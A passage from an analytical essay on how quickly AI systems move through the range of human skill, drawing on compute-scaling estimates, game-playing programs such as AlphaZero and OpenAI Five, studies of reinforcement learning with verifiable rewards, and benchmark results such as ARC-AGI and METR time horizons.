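Greenblatt's rounded range is 30 to 300 times as much computing, which would take 1.3 to 2.1 years at 15-fold growth a year. This implies a gain of 3.7 SD per tenfold increase in computing at the low end of the range and 2.2 SD at the high end, so he is relying on something close to his AlphaGo Zero figures rather than the 1.2 SD he prefers for AI research. With 1.2 SD, the upper end of his range would be more than a hundred times as high, though reaching it would take less than twice as long.

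More than half of the 5.5 SD is beyond the best human. The other 2.5 SD, from a skilled player to the champion, takes between six and 21 months at 15-fold growth. The distance from the median player to the champion is 4.5 SD, which takes between one and 3.2 years.

These times are short compared with the decades that chess programs needed, but much of the difference comes from faster growth in computing. If effective compute had doubled only every two years, as computing power did in the decades of chess progress, the climb from median player to champion would have taken 25 years even at 1.2 SD per factor of ten. Home computers took about 21 years to get from average to champion at chess, and better programs helped. The return on computing may therefore have been no higher in chess than Greenblatt expects for AI research.

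Growth could also be uneven. Wu reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation, 1.4 processor-years against 74. At threefold a year, better algorithms would take three and a half years to produce that gain. In shorter test runs, six changes to the method together cut the computation needed by a factor of about nine, though some of them work only for Go. Wu is the paper's only author, so a new method can apparently become much more efficient without a large research programme. That supports Byrnes's expectation of fast improvement with little research. It also supports Greenblatt's claim that the first impressive version would be inefficient, since AlphaZero had beaten the best programs before anyone made these improvements.

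The estimate also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Greenblatt offers a second description based on rank among human professionals, in which each factor of ten in effective compute improves a system's rank 20-fold, for instance from 200th to 10th. By this measure, going from 1,000th to first takes about 200 times as much effective compute. At 1.2 SD per factor of ten, a gain of 1.9 SD takes only 38 times as much. Greenblatt suspects that the SD scale makes progress near the top of the human range look faster than it will be, and that rank may be more accurate there. He prefers SDs beyond the best human. Crossing the human range may thus take somewhat longer than the table implies, even if he is right about the average rate.

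### OpenAI Five

In Go and Hex, both players see the whole board. *Dota 2* is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can only partly see, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned the game by self-play, mostly against its latest version and in a fifth of its matches against older ones.

OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in 2018. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation, and reports that the 2019 version won 99.9 per cent of games against the 2018 version. By the Elo formula, that win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 1,200 points, from less than a tenfold increase in computation. The comparison favours the newer version, because both played the latest release of the game, on which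 the older one had not trained.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) plots the program's skill against computation over the whole run, using TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The plot marks where the program began to beat various opponents, from random play to the world champions. The curve has the same bias against earlier versions. It also bends upwards late in training, around the time the developers gave the program control of another action and moved it to a major new version of the game, so the bend may be unrelated to passing human level.

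The total computation a project uses is a poor guide to how much it takes to move up the human range. OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). The developers changed the program more than 20 times during training without restarting it. They then trained a new version from scratch with the final settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much, and won over 98 per cent of games against the original.

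Two years earlier, OpenAI had trained a simpler program for one-on-one matches. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) gives a timeline of its results, which we convert into SDs. In early June the program beat a tester rated at about the 15th percentile of players, or 1 SD below the median. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional at the 99.99th percentile, or 3.7 SD above the median. On 10 August it beat one of the top players 6–0. The first two results are nearly 5 SD and about five weeks apart, but one narrow win doesn't show that the program was as good as its opponent. OpenAI credits the improvement to new features and better algorithms as well as more computation, so we can't work out from the timeline how many SDs the program gained per tenfold increase in computation.

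The full team game was also narrower than the one people play. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 characters, called heroes. The developers spent several weeks training versions with up to 25 heroes, which reached about the 95th percentile of players, or 1.6 SD above the median. OpenAI writes that these versions were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. It did not know why, and suggested that the network might be too small or that new heroes might need more time to catch up. Adding a few heroes was thus enough to keep a self-play program within the human range for longer than its developers could wait, although the same method produced a champion with 17 heroes.

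### Where the conversion breaks down

All of these programs got plenty of feedback. OpenAI Five, for example, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games in ten months. Where results come slowly, as in running a restaurant, more chips don't make them come sooner. Each tenfold increase in computing would then add fewer SDs as the system ran out of things it could learn from thinking, and a forecast that assumed a constant rate would predict too short a time.

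For most jobs, a system's gain in SDs is also hard to measure. Exams and programming contests have a known spread of human scores, but a system can improve by 1 SD on an exam for lawyers without becoming 1 SD better at practising law. Greenblatt expects AI to be far better than people at some parts of a profession by the time it matches experts overall. At current growth, its average skill might therefore pass through the human range within a year or two, well before its weakest skill does.

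## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models do many more kinds of work than a Go program, and since 2024 developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning to improve the leading ones. Their progress has led Yudkowsky to widen his estimate of the human range. In 2025 someone posted on social media that his drawing, which shows a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

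Some readers couldn't see what Yudkowsky was conceding, because they had taken the drawing to be about the vast space beyond Einstein, which recent AI has hardly tested. He explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. Other readers recalled that in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had expected AI to far surpass everyone within weeks or hours.

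One reader doubted that AI had fully entered the human range. Models may do most parts of a job better than the worst professionals, but in many professions they still can't do the whole job unaided. The reader thought tutoring and therapy were probably exceptions.

### A crawl or a steady climb

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, doubted that the drawing was wrong. In his view, language models quickly reached roughly human level because developers trained them to emulate people, and then improved very slowly. A model that resembles a dull person was easy to build because the internet supplies the examples, but no equally large collection of brilliant thinking is available. He also considered reinforcement learning less general than imitation and less efficient with computation. If he is right, the slow progress comes from how developers train language models, and we can't infer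 from it how fast another method would make the same progress.

Greenblatt answered that he did not see progress slowing to a crawl. He said the length of the tasks that models can complete had grown smoothly, and if anything somewhat faster after GPT-4 than in the years when developers were rapidly scaling up training on text.

Ruthenis replied that he meant progress within one training run, where a model goes from random parameters to roughly human level without new ideas from its developers, whereas each advance after that has required more research. In the fast takeoff Yudkowsky had imagined, a single training process would continue from random parameters through human level to superintelligence. Greenblatt maintained that performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation, as long as developers use the computation well. Another commenter suggested that the two agreed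 about the growth rate but judged how sudden it was against different spans of time. Three years of further progress can seem slow compared with a training run of a few months but fast compared with the history of AI.

Data from Epoch AI, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024, fit Greenblatt's description. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations scored little better than chance. Above that, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation. Better methods mattered too, since Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 35 per cent in 2024 with about a tenth of the estimated computation of GPT-4, whose June 2023 version scored 33. But these models learned mainly by imitation, so the data don't show whether reinforcement learning continues the trend.

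A third explanation for the slow crossing of the human range is that models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. The commenter who proposed it suggested measuring intelligence by how much data a learner needs to master something new, a measure on which people are still far ahead. If performance rises less with extra knowledge than with extra intelligence, a system that advances mainly by learning more facts and procedures will take a long time to cross that range. Someone objected that nobody has tried hard to make game-playing programs learn from few games, because self-play produces games so easily. The objector added that these programs' networks are perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks generally need less data.

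These views lead to different predictions as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. All allow for an initial burst of progress, because developers can multiply the reinforcement learning without adding much to total computation while it is a small part of it. If Ruthenis is right that reinforcement learning is the less efficient method, progress should then be slower than before the burst, except perhaps on tasks with checkable answers. If Greenblatt is right, overall performance should keep rising by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in computation. If imitation were the only thing keeping AI near human level, progress should speed up as the share of imitation falls, with no slowdown as models overtake the best people.

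### Training on checkable answers

The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem several times, often eight or sixteen, and writes out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answer against the correct one, or runs the model's code on tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Nobody has to supply the reasoning, so the model can find its own.

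A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, its *advantage* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

Suppose a model succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to these advantages. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

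*DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. In one run, the model's success rate on the AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, passing the average human entrant's. This is close to what Ruthenis said was missing, a single training process that continues through part of the human range. But the run started from a model already trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

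### New ability or better use of the old

The base model may have been able to solve these problems all along, only unreliably. Researchers test this by giving it many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries, known as *pass@k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries, on average, has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If reinforcement learning only raises the chance of success per try on problems that the base model can already sometimes solve, the trained model should do much better than the base model on the first try but no better when both get 256 tries.

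Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, including some of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained versions did better on the first try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did.

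The base models could solve hard problems by valid reasoning, not just by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest arithmetic problems that the models could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, which suggests that it could have produced such reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. In these experiments, imitating a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning made it more reliable.

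Several studies from 2026 find a similar effect, with qualifications. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard training made a model lose 6.3 per cent of the problems its base model could solve and gain 5.4 per cent that were new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems the base model rarely solves. When training includes only a few attempts at each of these problems, often none succeeds, and training can eliminate the rare correct approach while strengthening common ones.

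In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. Simple classifiers detected reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity about equally well at every stage. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start and only learned to give its best reasoning first. That is plausible for such a small improvement, but it would be rash to assume the same of much larger models trained for much longer.

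Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model's pass@256 score can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems. The score falls if the model loses more problems this way than it gains.

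Their experiments support this. After ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalising the failures, the model did better than the base model on difficult tests with 256 tries per problem. A refined version of the method raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60 per cent chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The comparison on whole tests is stronger evidence, because luck affects both models alike.

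Longer or better-aimed training also seems to help. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that its starting model failed however many tries it had. Cai and colleagues raised success within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But they also had the models imitate a teacher's worked solutions, about 20 in each of three rounds, so the gain did not come purely from trial and error, even though the examples were few.

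Long problems also make it harder to tell a new ability from better use of an old one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the probability of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a model can solve previously unsolvable problems by improving skills it already has. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes the proof about once in 38,000 tries. A model that gets 99 per cent right completes it more than one time in three. Even if reinforcement learning only makes each step more reliable, it can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes a long task into one that often does, which is part of the difference between a beginner and a skilled professional.

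### Self-play without human problems

In most of these experiments, people still write the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has one model both invent programming exercises and solve them, and a computer runs the code to establish the correct answers. In each exercise, the model must find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits some examples.

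The model also earns a reward for inventing useful exercises. If its average success rate on an exercise is *s*, the reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. For example, an exercise that it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875. The reward therefore favors harder exercises as the model improves, much as a Go program in self-play faces a stronger opponent as it improves.

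This training raised the average scores of two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, although the models had practised only on code. The system also scored 1.8 points higher, on average across mathematics and programming, than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-written problems. Larger models improved more, gaining 5.7 points overall at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

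Absolute Zero trains models without imitation, but only after they have learned from human text, and that earlier learning affected the results. A model with extra training on human-written code started 3.6 points behind one without it in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues show that a model can keep improving without human problems or solutions, but they don't show how much it would learn without human text.

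### Tests with a human baseline

A few tests allow a direct comparison between the leading systems and people. These can help show how quickly those systems have moved through the human range, which experiments on small models can't.

| Test | Human baseline | Earlier result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Average person: 60% | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026; 92.5%, July 2026 |
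| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive tasks) | People can solve every environment | 0.5%, March 2026 | 30.2%, July 2026; 62.7%, September 2026 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Rated contestants | 11th percentile, GPT-4o of May 2024 | 99.8th percentile, o3 of December 2024 |
| Programming World Finals (ICPC) | Best university team in 2025: 11 of 12 problems | — | 12 of 12, September 2025 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal: 29 of 42 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 | 28 points, July 2024 | 35 points, July 2025 |

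In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Models went from almost complete failure on this test to well above the average person in nine months. The Codeforces percentiles come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Models there went from worse than most contestants to better than nearly all in seven months. Nine months after o3, OpenAI's models solved every problem given to the best university teams.

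Progress at the Mathematical Olympiad was less complete. In 2024 DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal, but people had translated the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. They earned 35 points, just enough for gold, while five human contestants earned perfect scores.

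ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. Whether models have reached the human baseline therefore depends on how much of this software we count as part of the system.

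Progress did not stop near the average person's level on any of the tests, and in programming it continued past the level of the best human teams. This is hard to explain if models can only copy people, but we should expect the programming and mathematics results from reinforcement learning with plentiful feedback.

### What a rising score measures

These crossings probably look faster than they are. Suppose a model's ability rises at a steady rate and the model solves every problem below its own level. If the problems' difficulty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*, the model goes from 5 to 95 per cent correct while its ability rises by 3.3*s*. At one unit a month, this takes about ten months on a test where *s* is 3 and 40 months where *s* is 12. The model improves at the same rate on both tests, but its score rises faster on the one whose problems vary less in difficulty.

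Test designers also tend to choose problems that current models can't solve, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero, however capable models are at other things. Models had already surpassed the average person on the previous version of ARC-AGI when they scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so the low score didn't mean that they had only just entered the human range.

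Percentage scores also understate progress near 100 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, the last increase was 7.9 points, but it halved the errors, from 15.4 to 7.5 per cent. The ratio of right to wrong answers, a fairer measure, rose about 180-fold in the nine months to February 2026 and 2.2-fold in the next five. Even by this measure, progress was slower above the average person's level, though a few unusually hard or faulty puzzles could also cause such a slowdown.

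Errors in the problems make it harder to measure progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), but on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the corrections dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the early models may have been better than their scores suggested. The test also has no human baseline comparable to a contest ranking. Few mathematicians could solve problems from so many specialities, so a high score may reflect the model's breadth as well as its depth.

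Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these difficulties by combining many tests on one scale, so new tests can replace old ones that become too easy. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by an average of about 9.5 points a year in the first interval, 11.5 in the second and 16 in the third. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024.

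The acceleration coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning, and by September 2026 there is no sign of the slowdown that Ruthenis's view predicts once the gains that take little computation run out. We don't know whether those gains have run out, because developers rarely publish how they divide computation between the two kinds of training. They have also spent much more on computation overall, which could hide a fall in the gain from each tenfold increase. The index covers tasks that somebody can score, where reinforcement learning should do best. Greenblatt's description fits the data better so far, but the index doesn't rule out very slow progress in work that is hard to score.

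### Task length and rank among people

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a different measure. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures,

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which the success rate is one half.

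In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

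These figures show rapid progress, but not where a model ranks among people. A model that completes half of all eight-hour programming tasks has a horizon of eight hours, however well people do on those tasks. If the average programmer completes 40 per cent of them and the best completes 95 per cent, the model is slightly better than average. If the average programmer completes 80 per cent, the model is well below average. A model could also have a long horizon because it works reliably through long but routine tasks, while people still do much better on short tasks that need an original idea.

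### The forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were also consistent with a plateau. They fitted a *sigmoid*, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to the GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. A sigmoid rises ever faster up to an inflection point, then slows and levels off. The best fit placed the inflection on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing.

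Later models do not fit that curve. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which for this curve is June 2025. If the curve was no higher then than GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes two months later, it can never exceed 428 minutes, or about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in the month the forecast appeared. METR's estimates are uncertain at that length, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, but a reduction of that size would still leave a horizon of more than nine hours.

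Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which separates the base model's ability *b* from the reasoning ability *r* that later training adds:

*h* = γ₁*b*(1 + γ₂*r*),

where *b* and *r* each follow a sigmoid over time and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep the total rising steeply while the base model levels off. The fit puts the inflection for base models in November 2024, just after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning in June 2026. This resembles Ruthenis's account, in which imitation stalls and reinforcement learning provides a temporary lift. Unless another breakthrough follows, the total then levels off.

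This version is much harder to test. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while the trend keeps rising. METR's tasks are too short to measure horizons reliably at that level. Even with perfect measurements, the two forecasts would differ little after two months, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows by only about 40 per cent in two. GPT-6 Astra's September score on Epoch AI's index is some evidence against a plateau, but the index doesn't measure task length.

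Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they don't claim to have shown that AI will level off. They acknowledge that they judged the curves on the same few data points they had fitted them to. They are right that if the trend consists of several technologies that each rise and level off, its past smoothness doesn't guarantee that developers will find the next one in time. But nothing in their model ties the plateau to human level. It could come well below the best humans in one field and far above them in another.

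### Slower progress in research

Models seem to be progressing more slowly in research, where success is harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave systems based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The systems did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

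Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may have preferred their own approach. Satisfying specialists on their own question is also a high standard. A researcher who fails to meet it might still be better than most of the profession, so the rejections don't show where the systems rank. But it is informative that the systems handled the engineering, much of which they could check by running code, and fell short on an overall result that people had to judge.

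In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) finds that models' time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has been flat, while horizons on standard tests have risen quickly. Because these tasks come from a company's work, they should be less skewed than a benchmark toward neat, easily scored problems. But they are a narrow sample from one company, and a flat result could mean that the tasks became harder or that the measurement was too coarse. If Naam is right, models can cross the human range in contests within a year or two without improving nearly as fast at the work that contests are supposed to predict.

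These cases are consistent with the forecast that AI without imitation should slow down where feedback is scarce. They also fit Ruthenis's account, because he expects imitation to run out of good examples and reinforcement learning to generalise poorly. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that human level is a narrow range that any improving system soon passes in every field.

### How far the hybrids count

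The results in programming and mathematics are evidence about reinforcement learning in the upper part of the human range. Developers got models past the best university programming teams without examples from better programmers, because training rewarded any solution that passed the tests. The human range in programming contests can't be so wide that every method needs decades to cross it, since o3 came so soon after GPT-4o.

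The evidence is much weaker for the lower part of the human range. Imitation brought the models to the point where some of their attempts succeeded, and the experiments with repeated tries suggest it also supplied many of the solutions. The months of reinforcement learning followed years of work on base models, which were trained on centuries of human writing. A system without that preparation would need longer to reach the average person's level, and might also improve more slowly beyond it, because it would have fewer partly learned abilities for reinforcement learning to make reliable.

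Pretraining on human text could also be a handicap. A model may keep returning to familiar kinds of solution and never try an approach that no human text suggested, and the loss of rare solutions during training makes this worse. A method that explored more widely from the beginning might improve more slowly at first and then pass the best humans by a larger margin. For example, AlphaGo Zero overtook an identical network trained on human games, although Go provides perfect feedback.

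The hybrids are evidence about Byrnes's brain-like method mainly where the problem is the same for any learner. Like the hybrids, a brain-like AI could check a program in seconds and would have to wait for other researchers to judge its ideas. But it might learn far more from each attempt than a language model does, and we can't infer how much more from how fast language models improve.
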